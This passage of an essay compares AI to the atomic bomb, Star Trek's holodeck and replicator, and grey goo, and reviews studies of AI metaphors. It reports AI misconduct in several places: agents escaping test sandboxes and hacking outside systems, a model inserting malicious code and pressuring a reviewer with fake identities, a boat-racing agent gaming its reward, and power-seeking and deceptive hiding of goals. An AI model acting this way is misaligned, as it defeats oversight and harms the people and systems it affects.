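Spencer Weart, another historian, argues in *Nuclear Fear* that many of the images were older than the bomb and came from legends about alchemists, forbidden knowledge and the end of the world. This fits a 1904 lecture, quoted by Tallarita, in which the chemist Frederick Soddy said that whoever controlled the energy in the atom "could destroy the earth if he chose". If Weart is right, people already had some of the dread they attached to the bomb, and they may now be attaching the same dread to AI.

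Kreitner (2026), in *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*, finds that writers in the American magazine *The Nation* were asking questions about the bomb in the 1940s that people now ask about AI. This is hardly a reason to relax, because the danger they feared was real and still exists.

### Property by property

| | Atomic bomb | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can build it?** | A few states | Mainly private companies |
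| **What is scarce?** | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| **How visible is it?** | Reactors and centrifuges are hard to hide | A finished model is a file |
| **How fast is the harm?** | Minutes | Anything from a sudden attack to years of slow damage |
| **Can civilian use be kept apart?** | Largely | Hardly at all |
| **Can the thing itself act?** | No | Yes, when people run it as an agent |

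The strongest similarity between AI and the atomic bomb is that both depend on a scarce input. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that few states could enrich uranium on an industrial scale, and that few organisations have the chips to train a leading AI model. In their account, the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Controls on chips can therefore limit who builds the most capable models. They do much less once somebody has published or stolen a model, because copying it costs almost nothing, whereas each new bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium.

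Ownership is a bigger difference. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. Galloway (2026), in *Oppenheimer, Inc*, asks whether Americans in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise venture capital and sell bombs to the United Arab Emirates and Procter & Gamble. Gibbons still sees a similarity, because an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. However, a launch could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, whereas the harm Gibbons has in mind comes later, when other people misuse the model.

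The civilian uses of nuclear technology are fairly easy to separate from the military ones. A power station can run without bomb-grade fuel, so the United States has been able to help nearly 50 countries with nuclear energy under agreements meant to keep them from making weapons. AI has no such dividing line, since a model that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist design a nerve agent. Inspectors could not remove the dangerous ability by looking for a separate machine, because both abilities are in the same model.

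Visibility matters because states rarely keep agreements they cannot check. Matthews takes a lesson from the physicist Niels Bohr, who urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before mistrust led to an arms race. For AI, Matthews suggests that countries share information about who is buying chips and who is training which kinds of models, and that chips be built so other countries can audit their use. This would make part of AI development more visible, though it would not help anyone find a copied file.

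### Is another comparison better?

Klyman and Piliero conclude that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities. They want governments to focus on how states behave, since AI will spread. One of their models is the US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which let both navies keep their ships but restricted dangerous manoeuvres. They still think some nuclear lessons apply to AI. The United States shared with the Soviet Union a type of lock that prevents the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, and rivals could share AI safety technology in the same way.

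In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Stanford researchers propose nuclear winter as a better model for AI's dangers than a sudden explosion. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting. The researchers expect AI to do harm through similar chains of disruption, such as disinformation that destroys trust and weakens democracy. They also fear that all-or-nothing thinking, which made the nuclear arms race more dangerous, will do the same for AI. Their comparison describes gradual damage well, but it doesn't justify dismissing sudden damage, because a society can suffer from both.

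Amar Bhidé, a scholar of business and innovation, considers any nuclear comparison too dramatic. In *The Boring Truth About AI*, published by Project Syndicate, he groups AI with telephones, vaccines and steam engines, which improved gradually through the work of many people. General-purpose technologies often do develop that way, and businesses may take decades to reorganise around AI. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within months of its release, so a fault in a popular model can reach much of the world before businesses have reorganised. Matthews accepts that AI resembles electricity more than fission in the breadth of its uses, but defends the nuclear comparison because it conveys speed. The bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki less than seven years after the first experiments that split the nucleus.

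Some critics suspect that AI companies like the comparison because it makes their products sound powerful. Matthews heard one critic liken it to boasting about a dangerously fast car. He replies that several leading figures at these companies were writing about uncontrollable AI years before they had anything to sell. Their early writing is decent evidence that they are sincere, though their belief can also help their companies commercially.

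Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, defends the comparison on different grounds. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, he argues that the world has cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should make the same effort for AI. His claim is about how much effort the danger deserves, so the differences that critics list do not refute it, though they do show that the same effort may need other methods. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, think governments' more urgent task is to regulate AI at home before they attempt international agreements.

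David Robinson, a safety researcher who left OpenAI, argues that AI laboratories should run like nuclear power plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). A reactor is a useful machine that private companies may operate under strict rules, so this comparison suggests licences and safety engineering. It also fits the ownership of AI better than the bomb comparison does.

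### Would an "AI Hiroshima" bring people together?

Many people expect governments to act only after a disaster. Klyman and Piliero observe that nuclear controls were a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hope that AI can be controlled without a similar catastrophe. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, the historian Garton Ash (2026) considers some kind of AI disaster more than 90% likely. He fears that even an AI Hiroshima would not unite people enough to control the danger, because companies would still compete for profit and the United States and China for power.

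The aftermath of the Hiroshima bombing supports this view. The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed within about a year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968, when five states already had the bomb. Hiroshima may have made leaders more reluctant to use nuclear weapons, but it did not stop them from building thousands.

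The phrase also suggests the wrong kind of event. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima did what its makers intended, and people knew within days who had dropped it. After an AI disaster, people might argue for months about whether the cause was the model, its developer or a criminal who misused it. If the disaster were an accident, the Chernobyl reactor explosion would be a closer parallel.

### A bomb has no goals

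The bomb comparison can understate the danger of AI, though critics usually say it exaggerates it. A bomb does nothing until somebody sets it off. It cannot make plans, copy itself or hide from its owners, but AI agents can already do some of these things. Garton Ash describes agents from several companies that broke out of their restricted test environments in 2026 and hacked into outside systems. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the person reviewing it.

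Hinton argues, and Garton Ash repeats, that an AI system may try to acquire power whatever task people have set, because power is useful for almost any goal. The system would not need to hate people to do this. In the 2026 incidents, agents broke rules while pursuing their tasks. These incidents illustrate a type of danger for which nuclear weapons offer no precedent, though they do not show that a future system would succeed in taking control from people.

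The possibility of losing control of AI weakens one of the most influential implications of the atomic bomb comparison, that the safest course is to build the technology before a rival does. The United States could control the bomb after winning the race to build it. A country that won a race to build superintelligent AI by neglecting safety might be unable to control it, and its rivals would then be in as much danger as the winner.

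## Science fiction: what the holodeck and the replicator lead people to expect

The holodeck and the replicator give people a picture of what using AI might be like, which the gold rush and the atomic bomb don't. In *Star Trek*, a person asks for something in ordinary words and a machine produces it, as with a chatbot. But the two devices never existed, so people can't check the comparison against historical records as they can with the California goldfields or Los Alamos, and scriptwriters could change how the devices worked whenever a plot required it.

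### Machines that grant requests

Both devices became famous through *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994), a series set on the starship Enterprise in the 24th century. The holodeck is an empty room until a crew member tells the computer what to simulate. A request for Victorian London fills the room with streets, fog and people who can hold a conversation. The replicator is an alcove that turns energy into objects. When Captain Picard says "tea, Earl Grey, hot", a full cup appears.

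The first implication for AI is that anyone can ask for what they want, without skill or money. The officers whom viewers usually follow can do this. In the spin-off *Deep Space Nine*, however, the barkeeper Quark rents out holodecks, and the stranded crew of *Voyager* ration their replicators because energy is short. Subscriptions and scarce chips make AI in 2026 more like Quark's bar than the Enterprise, though most people probably picture the Enterprise.

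Star Trek rarely shows who owns the holodeck or the replicator, or who decides what they won't make, so power seems to belong to whoever gives the order. On the Enterprise, the owner is Starfleet, the crew's employer, which they mostly trust. Customers of an AI company have less reason to assume that the owner's interests match theirs.

The danger in holodeck stories is usually a malfunction, and there are enough of these that *Star Trek's 5 Most Spectacular Holodeck Malfunctions, Ranked* (Seibold, 2026) covers only a selection. As early as 1974, the ship's computer in the animated series trapped three of the crew inside a forerunner of the holodeck. The other danger is escape into fantasy. In the 1990 episode "Hollow Pursuits", a shy engineer neglects his work to spend time with simulated versions of his colleagues, who are more agreeable than the real ones. People now have a similar worry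 that AI companions will replace friends. In both kinds of story, the harm mostly stays aboard one ship, and the crew usually fix the problem by the end of the episode. Someone who expects AI to follow the same pattern will expect its failures to be local and easy to repair.

### How close is a real holodeck?

The closest real systems to the holodeck are world models, AI systems that predict how an environment will change and how a user's actions will affect it. Google DeepMind announced one, *Genie 3*, in August 2025. According to Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), a user types a description and can then move around the resulting scene in real time, at 24 frames per second. The user can also type further requests to change the weather or add a character.

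Genie 3 generates one frame at a time, basing each on the earlier frames and the user's latest action, without a stored map of the place it shows. If the user walks away from a temple and comes back, the model has to reconstruct the temple's appearance from the earlier frames. Small errors build up, so the scene stayed consistent for only a few minutes, and the model's visual memory went back about one minute. Parker-Holder and Fruchter also report that the model could not reproduce real places exactly, had trouble with interactions between several independent characters, and often garbled written text unless the user had supplied the words.

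Road to VR's *Google's 'Genie 3' Interactive Generative Video Model Takes Us One Step Closer* compared Genie 3 to the holodeck in its headline but noted that the model worked only on flat screens. Four months earlier, Campbell and Lai (2025) had written in *AI Learned to Talk. Now it's Learning to Build Reality*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that world models were "inching toward" a real holodeck. The comparison helps investors because it presents an early technology as the first version of something people already want.

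Google DeepMind released a successor, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026, adding sound and characters that can speak with the user. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* gives the limit as about a minute of continuous interaction and warns that objects may drift or change over time. Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that a scene can stay consistent for up to two minutes. Under either limit, a holodeck-style story could last only a minute or two.

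Access has widened, but not to everybody. At first only a small group of academics and creators could use Genie 3. In January 2026 Google opened it to adults in the United States who subscribed to its AI Ultra plan, with a limit of 60 seconds per world (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). Genie 4 went first to chosen testers and then, on 18 November, to eligible Ultra subscribers (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Tencent's HunyuanWorld is open source, but running it takes professional-grade hardware (Starling Lab, 2026). Google also decides what Genie 4 may not generate and puts an invisible watermark on everything it does generate, so the technology's owner, who hardly appears in *Star Trek*, is involved in every session.

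The comparison also leaves out one of the main reasons for building world models. People use the holodeck for training and amusement, but Google DeepMind also wants to use Genie's worlds to train robots and AI agents. It regards world models as a step towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Training agents this way matters more for AI risk than letting people explore simulated landscapes, because an agent trained in simulated worlds may later act in the real one.

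### An opponent for Data

The *Next Generation* episode "Elementary, Dear Data", first broadcast on 5 December 1988, is about a badly worded request. Data, an android officer, plays Sherlock Holmes on the holodeck with the engineer Geordi La Forge. Data has memorised every Holmes story and solves the case within minutes, which spoils the game, so La Forge tells the computer to create a new mystery with an adversary capable of defeating Data.

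La Forge means a villain clever enough to challenge Holmes, the part Data is playing. But he names Data in the request, and Data is an android with abilities far beyond a human's, so the ship's computer gives Holmes's enemy, Professor Moriarty, real intelligence and access to its systems. Moriarty realises he is in a simulation, has the ship's doctor, Dr Pulaski, kidnapped, and gains access to the controls that keep the ship stable.

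The computer has done what La Forge said, so an engineer looking for a fault would find none. Nobody asked for a villain who was self-aware or could endanger the ship, but both traits help him defeat Data. Hinton's argument that power is useful for almost any goal follows the same logic.

Real systems also do what a request literally says while defeating its purpose. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an AI agent to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. They rewarded it for scoring points, expecting this to teach it to win races. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

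The *CoastRunners* agent also shows what the episode leaves out. La Forge's mistake is a single phrase, and he can see what was wrong as soon as he remembers it. Developers train a modern AI system with rewards and examples over a long period, and the system may learn a goal that nobody wrote down, in which case they have no sentence to correct.

The episode also draws attention to the wording of the request rather than to a simpler failure, the game's access to the ship's controls. A well-designed ship would have kept the two apart, so that even a very foolish request did no harm outside the holodeck. AI developers try to create this separation by testing agents in restricted environments. Agents broke out of such environments in 2026, which suggests that separation is harder than it sounds.

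Moriarty is also unusually easy to deal with. He reveals himself, explains that he wants to go on existing and gives up control after a conversation with Picard. In the 1993 sequel, "Ship in a Bottle", he obtains Picard's command codes by deceiving him with a simulation of the ship. The sequel is closer to what safety researchers fear, since a system that wanted to keep its power would have good reason to hide that. The episodes make such behaviour easy to grasp, but they are not evidence that an AI system will act this way. A viewer can take from them either that requests need careful wording or that a polite talk will settle matters.

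### Who gets the replicator?

The replicator gives people a picture of abundance. *Star Trek Knew 50 Years Ago That Robots Would Take All of Our Jobs* (Saadia, 2016) describes a society in which machines make most goods for free and nobody has to work. Saadia, who wrote a book on the economics of the series, calls the replicator's workings pure fantasy and is interested instead in the social arrangement around it, in which the replicator is a public good and abundance is a political choice as well as a technical achievement.

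Saadia supports this with real technologies. CERN, the European physics laboratory, released the World Wide Web without charging for licences. The American government spends about a billion dollars a year on the satellite navigation system GPS, which anyone may use. That is about 33 cents for each of an estimated three billion receivers. But a satellite sends out the same signal however many people receive it, whereas every request to an AI model uses chips and electricity. If AI were free for everybody, somebody would still have to pay for it, and the bill would grow with use.

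Jerry Davis, a professor of business and sociology, applies the comparison to AI that writes software. In *Will the AI revolution be democratized?*, Davis (2026) imagines a business owner asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for a replica of the accounting program QuickBooks instead of paying a monthly fee for it. Plumbers and home health cooperatives in Detroit could get whatever tools they needed by describing them. Davis acknowledges that they would all depend on Anthropic, which depends on Google and Amazon for investment and computing power. He places his hope in shared alternatives such as Apertus, a fully open model that Swiss research institutions trained on a public supercomputer.

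Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, makes the boldest predictions of abundance. In November 2025 he told an investment forum in Washington that work would be optional within ten to twenty years and that money would eventually stop mattering. Graham notes in *Work in the Future* that Musk expects humanoid robots such as Tesla's Optimus to work throughout society. Tesla would sell those robots, so Musk has a commercial interest in the prediction. The prediction leaves open how people without wages would get a share of what the robots make.

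In *Star Trek*, technology alone does not bring shared abundance. Rottinghaus, Pluretti and Sutko (2016) point out in *The End of Material Scarcity* that people on Earth gave up private accumulation after their first meeting with aliens, several hundred years before they had replicators. The Ferengi, an alien species, also have replicators but use them to make more profit. The two societies differ in what people value and who owns things.

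A script cannot prove that values have to change first, because its writers could have put the events in any order. Saadia's real cases better support a narrower claim, that somebody has to decide to share a technology and somebody has to pay for it. Saadia and the critics agree on this, and both reject the idea that better machines automatically bring abundance for all. The fear from the gold rush comparison, that a few companies will take most of the wealth, therefore applies to the replicator as well.

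The change could also be hard on people who live through it. In the blog post *Replicators*, Ben Werdmuller wonders about the years when a machine could already copy an artist's work but the artist still needed money to live. *Star Trek* hardly shows that period, but illustrators and programmers may be in it now.

Land and attention would stay scarce even with perfect replicators. Picard's family keeps a vineyard in France, and no replicator can make more land there. Georgia Tech's *Fascinating* (2026) reports that at a *Star Trek* convention in November 2026, some actors welcomed AI because it would let more people tell stories, while others feared that a flood of generic work would keep those people from being noticed.

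### The precedent of grey goo

People have hoped for a real replicator before. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed assemblers, machines the size of molecules that would build objects atom by atom. Assemblers could make almost anything cheaply, including more assemblers. Drexler supposed that one could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. Ten hours contain 36 such periods, and the number of machines doubles in each:

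2³⁶ ≈ 68.7 billion

In less than two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, although Drexler noted that they would run out of raw materials long before that. The fear that escaped assemblers might consume the living world became known as "grey goo".

The image spread widely. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) is about a swarm of tiny self-copying machines that escapes from a laboratory. In 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. The chemist Richard Smalley, who denied that assemblers could work, accused Drexler of frightening children. By 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix were arguing that molecular factories would not need free-roaming, self-copying machines.

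Surveys found little sign of panic about nanotechnology. In a study published in 2004, Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie questioned 1,536 Americans and found that most knew little about it, but that people were more hopeful than worried. The risk they most wanted to avoid was losing their privacy to tiny surveillance devices. In a British survey that year, only 29% had heard of nanotechnology. Among those who could say what it was, 68% thought it would improve life and 4% thought it would make life worse.

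These surveys show that a frightening image can circulate without turning most people against a technology. The image may still have affected opinion, since nobody knows how people would have answered if they had never encountered it. Grey goo did influence how experts spent their time. When the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the Royal Academy of Engineering examined nanotechnology for the British government in 2004, they had to address the fear before turning to the more immediate question of whether tiny particles were toxic.

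Nanotechnology is an imperfect guide to AI because people rarely knew when they were using it. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day can check a frightening story against their own experience, and news of AI agents breaking rules can make the story seem more plausible. People's existing values also affect how they respond to information about a technology. In a study reported in 2009, Dan Kahan and colleagues gave more than 1,800 Americans either almost no information about nanotechnology or a balanced account of its risks and benefits. The balanced account made people with different cultural outlooks disagree more.

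### What audiences take from the stories

Scripts can show which ideas a comparison makes available, but not which ones viewers adopt. The computer scientist Mark Riedl told Georgia Tech that he picked "The Ultimate Computer", from 1968, as the *Star Trek* episode that best exemplifies AI, because the crew fear that a computer able to run the whole ship will make them obsolete. He contrasts it with *The Next Generation*, in which the computer could do most of the crew's jobs but people have chosen to keep human judgement. Another viewer may chiefly remember that the computer in the 1968 episode attacks friendly ships and resists every attempt to switch it off. The episode can therefore support worry about jobs, worry about loss of control or, next to the later series, some confidence that society can choose to keep human judgement.

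In December 2018 the Royal Society published the results of a project on AI narratives, run with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. The project concluded that popular English-language stories tended towards extreme hopes or fears and dwelt on humanlike robots, and warned that such stories could distract people from more immediate problems. These conclusions came from workshops with scientists, scholars and writers, so they are informed opinions about the stories' influence rather than measurements of it. They also date from before most people had used a chatbot.

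*Scary Robots* (Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal, 2019) asked a representative sample of 1,078 people in Britain about four hopeful and four fearful narratives of AI. A quarter of them thought that AI meant robots. Only two narratives, that AI would make life easier and that it would extend life, produced more excitement than concern.

The first of these is close to the promise of the replicator. The holodeck's promise resembles another hopeful narrative, in which AI satisfies people's desires and keeps them company, but that narrative caused more concern than excitement. A comparison meant to make AI attractive can evidently alarm people instead. But the survey described the narratives without mentioning *Star Trek*, so it cannot show where people's feelings about them came from. Respondents also felt that they had no control over how AI developed, and many attributed this to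 the power of companies or governments.

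## Studies of language: which comparisons the press and the public use

A comparison can change opinion only if people come across it, and film scripts and court records don't show how often they do. To study how comparisons are used, some researchers label the comparisons in published texts, such as news articles. Others ask members of the public to finish a sentence such as "AI is like…" in their own words.

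### How to identify a metaphor

Many metaphors are so ordinary that readers don't notice them, so linguists need a rule for spotting them. The Pragglejaz Group, a team of metaphor researchers, published a widely used one in 2007. The analyst reads the whole text, then works out what each word or fixed phrase means in context and whether it has a more basic meaning elsewhere, one that is more concrete, more precise, closer to bodily action or historically older. If the two meanings contrast, but a reader can understand the contextual meaning by comparison with the basic one, the word or phrase counts as a metaphor. Nguyen (2024), in *Conceptual Metaphors of Artificial Intelligence and AI Development in The Guardian Newspaper*, applies the rule to "the coming of age" of AI. The basic meaning of the phrase is reaching legal adulthood, which software never does, but a reader can understand AI's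 development by comparison with growing up, so the phrase is metaphorical.

The rule still leaves room for judgement, so it is good practice for two people to label the same texts separately and compare results. The percentage on which they agree can mislead, because coders will sometimes agree by luck. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

*kappa* = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

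Suppose two coders each call 20% of phrases metaphorical and agree on 90% of all phrases. By chance they would agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

After finding a metaphor, the analyst has to classify it. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, points out that scholars label very similar language "conflict", "war" or "battle", which makes their findings hard to compare. To create a shared list of categories, Stone sorted 685 metaphors from MetaNet, a metaphor database, and checked the categories against 82 studies of political language. The list has 22 main categories and 27 subcategories. Stone leaves it to later research to test whether different coders would apply them the same way.

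Stone's list includes war and race, but not gold rushes, nuclear weapons or science fiction. Stone treats "arms race" as a blend of war and race. A coder could file "AI gold rush" under transaction, or under race with every company that "sprints" for market share. A count based on this list could show that competition is a common theme without showing how many writers compared AI to the gold rush.

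### Races and wars in the news

For *Reframing Datafication*, Paganoni and Becerra (2026) gathered 836 English-language and 826 Spanish-language articles about big data and AI from October 2019 to July 2024. The English articles came from 12 newspapers in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, and the Spanish ones from nine outlets in Argentina, Chile, Mexico and Spain. A computer program grouped nouns that tended to occur together into 20 topics for each collection. The two researchers each named the topics independently and settled their differences by discussion, but they gave no figure for how often they had agreed. They then combined the topics into six narratives.

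| Narrative | Typical subjects | Where it is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| **AI versus human** | Whether AI can match people or wipe them out | Similar in both languages |
| **Popularisation of AI** | Chatbots, image generators, predictions | Chatbots and images in Spanish |
| **Technology as business** | Investment and rivalry between companies | English |
| **Surveillance** | Data collection, facial recognition | English |
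| **Data politics** | Regulation, energy use, the United States and China | Energy and China in English, European law in Spanish |
| **The datafied society** | Schools, hospitals, jobs | Schools and jobs in Spanish |

The comparisons in these articles vary with the subject. Business stories used phrases like "chatbot wars" and "AI race", while stories about the United States and China used "arms race" or "Cold War 2.0". Articles on police cameras referred to Big Brother, from George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the closest to a science fiction comparison among the study's main examples. Paganoni and Becerra also notice that writers had often described big data as a flood or "the new oil", but later compared AI to human beings.

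Warnings of extinction belong to the "AI versus human" narrative, much of which came from technology leaders. Paganoni and Becerra object that such warnings draw attention away from AI's existing military uses. They also find the business coverage euphoric. Press coverage as a whole may be more sober. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from 2020 to 2023, which found their coverage more nuanced and critical than scholars had assumed.

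Paganoni and Becerra quote metaphors but don't count them. Nguyen counts them in a much smaller collection of 33 Guardian articles, nearly all from 2023, totalling about 28,900 words. Of the 141 metaphorical expressions Nguyen found, 103 described AI itself. Ninety-one of these presented AI as a human being, nine as an animal and three as a natural force, such as a tidal wave. The other 38 expressions described the development of AI, 35 of them as a race or a war.

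Nguyen also lists five expressions under the heading "AI is a nuclear bomb", a category that the totals leave out. Only two are clearly nuclear comparisons: a warning that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear war, and an expert's remark likening Meta's release of an AI model to handing out a template for a nuclear bomb. The other three need not refer to a bomb. One says that ChatGPT "exploded" into public life, another mentions the "proliferation" of false information, and the third is "arms race", a phrase people used before 1945. Nguyen has no gold rush category and files "the rush into AI" under race.

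The figure of 91 human comparisons also depends on generous coding. Nguyen's examples include a sentence about AI helping people answer emails, which a stricter coder might treat as plain description. Nguyen coded the articles alone. The sample isn't random, because Nguyen found the articles through Google and the Guardian's suggestions for further reading.

Other researchers choose dramatic examples on purpose. In *Metaphorical conceptualization of AI in digital discourse*, Esbrí-Blasco picked vivid metaphors from blog posts, such as AI as an alien invading the planet, and left out "AI is a tool" as too generic. That choice is reasonable for a study of what rich metaphors mean, but anyone who treated the examples as a sample of what bloggers write would probably think bloggers are more alarmed than they are.

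None of these studies counts comparisons to the gold rush or to *Star Trek*, and the only figure for nuclear comparisons comes from Nguyen, who found a handful. The studies support the claim that journalists often describe AI development as a contest, but not that any of the three comparisons dominates the news.

### What people compare AI to

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___", and told them there were no wrong answers. They recruited about 1,000 people a month, in 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of nearly 13,000 participants, 11,790 gave a valid metaphor. Cheng and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, and threw out 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's.

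To group the answers, the researchers used a language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A program then sorted about 80% of the answers into 50 clusters. The researchers read these clusters and merged them by discussion into 20 groups. They added each leftover answer to a group if it was similar enough, which left about a tenth of all answers ungrouped.

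The largest groups compared AI to a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) and a computer (7%). Another 4% chose a genie, wizard or fortune teller, 3% a teacher, 2% a friend and 1% a god. Fifty-seven people, or 0.5%, called AI a thief. Individual answers were often funnier than these labels, such as one participant's comparison of AI to an uncle who is right half the time.

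Cheng and colleagues also scored each answer for human-likeness. For "AI is a teacher", a language model estimates how probable the sentence would be with "he" or "she" in place of "AI", and how probable with "it":

*score* = log(*probability of "he" or "she"* / *probability of "it"*)

A metaphor with a score above zero counts as human-like. To measure warmth and competence, the researchers scored each answer from −1 to 1 by comparing it with long lists of words that people associate with those qualities or their opposites.

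Over the period, people increasingly compared AI to a teacher, friend or assistant, and less often to a computer or search engine. The human-likeness they attributed to AI rose by 34% and the warmth by 41%, while the competence fell by 8%.

The warmth figure needs some caution because scores run from −1 to 1, so a small change can be a large percentage if the starting score is close to zero. The scoring also makes mistakes, such as rating "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm, and a friend who can't get up and leave as cold. Such errors matter less in averages over thousands of answers, provided they don't all shift scores in the same direction.

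### How much a metaphor predicts

The participants also said how far they trusted AI to be accurate, beneficial and safe, and how willing they were to rely on it and share information with it. Cheng and colleagues then tested how well a statistical model could predict these answers. They report the result as *r²*, which measures how much better the model does than simply guessing the average for everybody:

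*r²* = 1 − (*model's squared errors* / *squared errors from guessing the average*)

An *r²* of 0 means the model is no better than that guess, and 1 means it predicts every answer exactly. The model reached 0.21 for trust and 0.18 for willingness to adopt AI. For trust, the squared errors were 21% smaller than with the guess, but the typical error was only about 11% smaller, because the square root of 0.79 is 0.89.

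According to the paper's abstract, these figures come from the metaphors and their scores, but the model also included age, gender, race, the month and how often people used AI. Adding the information in stages shows what each part contributed.

| Information in the model | Trust | Willingness to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **Age, gender, race, month and AI use** | 12% | 10% |
| **Adding the metaphor's group** | +3 points | +2 points |
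| **Adding human-likeness, warmth and competence** | +6 points | +5 points |
| **Whole model (rounded)** | 21% | 18% |

The metaphor and its scores explained a further nine percentage points of the variation in trust and about eight in adoption. That is a respectable result for a one-sentence answer, though most of the differences between people remain unexplained. Metaphors that conveyed warmth and competence were associated with more trust, as were comparisons to a brain or a god, while "thief" was associated with much less.

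Women trusted AI less than men did and were less willing to adopt it. When comparing metaphors, Cheng and colleagues grouped women with non-binary people. This group described AI as colder and less competent but more human-like than men did, and more often compared it to robots and genies. Men more often chose teachers, search engines and computers. Non-white participants, particularly Black participants, trusted AI more than white participants did. They also described it as warmer, more competent and more human-like, and more often compared it to gods and genies, while white participants more often compared it to a search engine.

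Older participants also trusted AI more and were more likely to call it a friend, though they described it as less competent. "Older" in this study means over about 37. Cheng and colleagues describe their sample as nationally representative, but about two-thirds of participants had a university degree, far above the national share. In most months, fewer than 3% were 65 or over, compared with more than a fifth of American adults, so the finding about age may not apply to pensioners.

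### Do people talk like headlines?

People mostly don't compare AI to the gold rush, the atomic bomb or the holodeck. None of the 20 groups of comparisons in the study by Cheng and colleagues is about weapons or gold rushes. Some people in the robot group mentioned the Terminator, but the study doesn't count science fiction separately. Of the groups, the genie is closest to the Star Trek replicator, which also grants requests made in ordinary words. The researchers have published the answers, so anyone could search them for rarer comparisons. The pupils quoted in *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students* likened generative AI to a friend, a psychologist, a brain and a wise person.

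The public and the press both tend to compare AI to a person. According to lecture slides from Stanford University, which apply the same human-likeness score to research on language models, news headlines score higher than the scientific papers they cover. The public may therefore have learned the habit partly from journalists, though people could also pick it up by chatting with a machine that answers politely in full sentences.

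Cheng and colleagues asked for the best metaphor for "how AI works", and that wording may also have kept dramatic comparisons out. A gold rush describes what investors do, and a bomb describes what AI might do to the world. Someone who fears a catastrophe could still truthfully answer that AI works like a search engine. Some participants wrote about consequences anyway, including one who expected AI to make everyone lazier, as smartphones had. Asking what AI will do to society might draw more comparisons to the bomb. The FrameWorks Institute, an American communications research group, has studied how people think about AI through longer interviews, which can cover both questions.

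### From crystal balls to fast food

In August 2024 the linguist Brigitte Nerlich and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, listed the metaphors for AI then in circulation, and a year later they compared that list with a new one. *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* (2025), a post on Nerlich's blog Making Science Public, describes the differences. The first list was full of crystal balls, oracles and wizards, and many of its warnings were general. Nerlich calls the nuclear bomb "dramatic but vague" and groups it with Pandora's box and the double-edged sword. The second list includes fast food, plastic and a distorting mirror, and its warnings are about particular harms. "Theft-tech", for instance, is an accusation that AI's makers build on stolen knowledge. Nerlich also sees attention moving from what AI does for individual users to its effects on society, and a few early signs of better-informed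 optimism.

Nerlich points out that a vague warning lets everybody imagine a different danger, while a specific one gives people something to discuss and perhaps fix. This criticism is fair when the bomb is used as a slogan, but less so when writers spell out which features of nuclear weapons they mean. Nerlich (2024) had already linked the dispute over such comparisons to the wider debate about existential risk, and thought it more realistic to worry that AI would pollute human knowledge.

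The shift between the two lists may be smaller than it looks. The 2024 list came from public discussion and the 2025 list mainly from academic papers, often written to criticise AI. Nerlich acknowledges that the people making the metaphors had changed too. The later list still includes a dramatic metaphor, "doomsday machine". Cheng and colleagues found that Americans' comparisons grew warmer up to August 2024, so scholars could have become more critical while the public became fonder of chatbots.

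*Metaphors for AI*, Nerlich's survey of the research for Making Science Public, found little work on economic metaphors such as "AI bubble", which probably helps explain why there is no count for the gold rush comparison. It also found no academic analysis of AI safety metaphors such as "guardrails". Nerlich quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, asking whether people on a dangerous path need guardrails or a different path.

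### Cause or expression

People who call AI a thief and distrust it would give Cheng and colleagues the same answers, even if they had different reasons. An illustrator might use the word and distrust AI because of work lost to an image generator. Another person might already distrust AI and choose "thief" because it suits the feeling. A third might have become suspicious because they heard AI called a thief. Only in the third case did the metaphor change an attitude.

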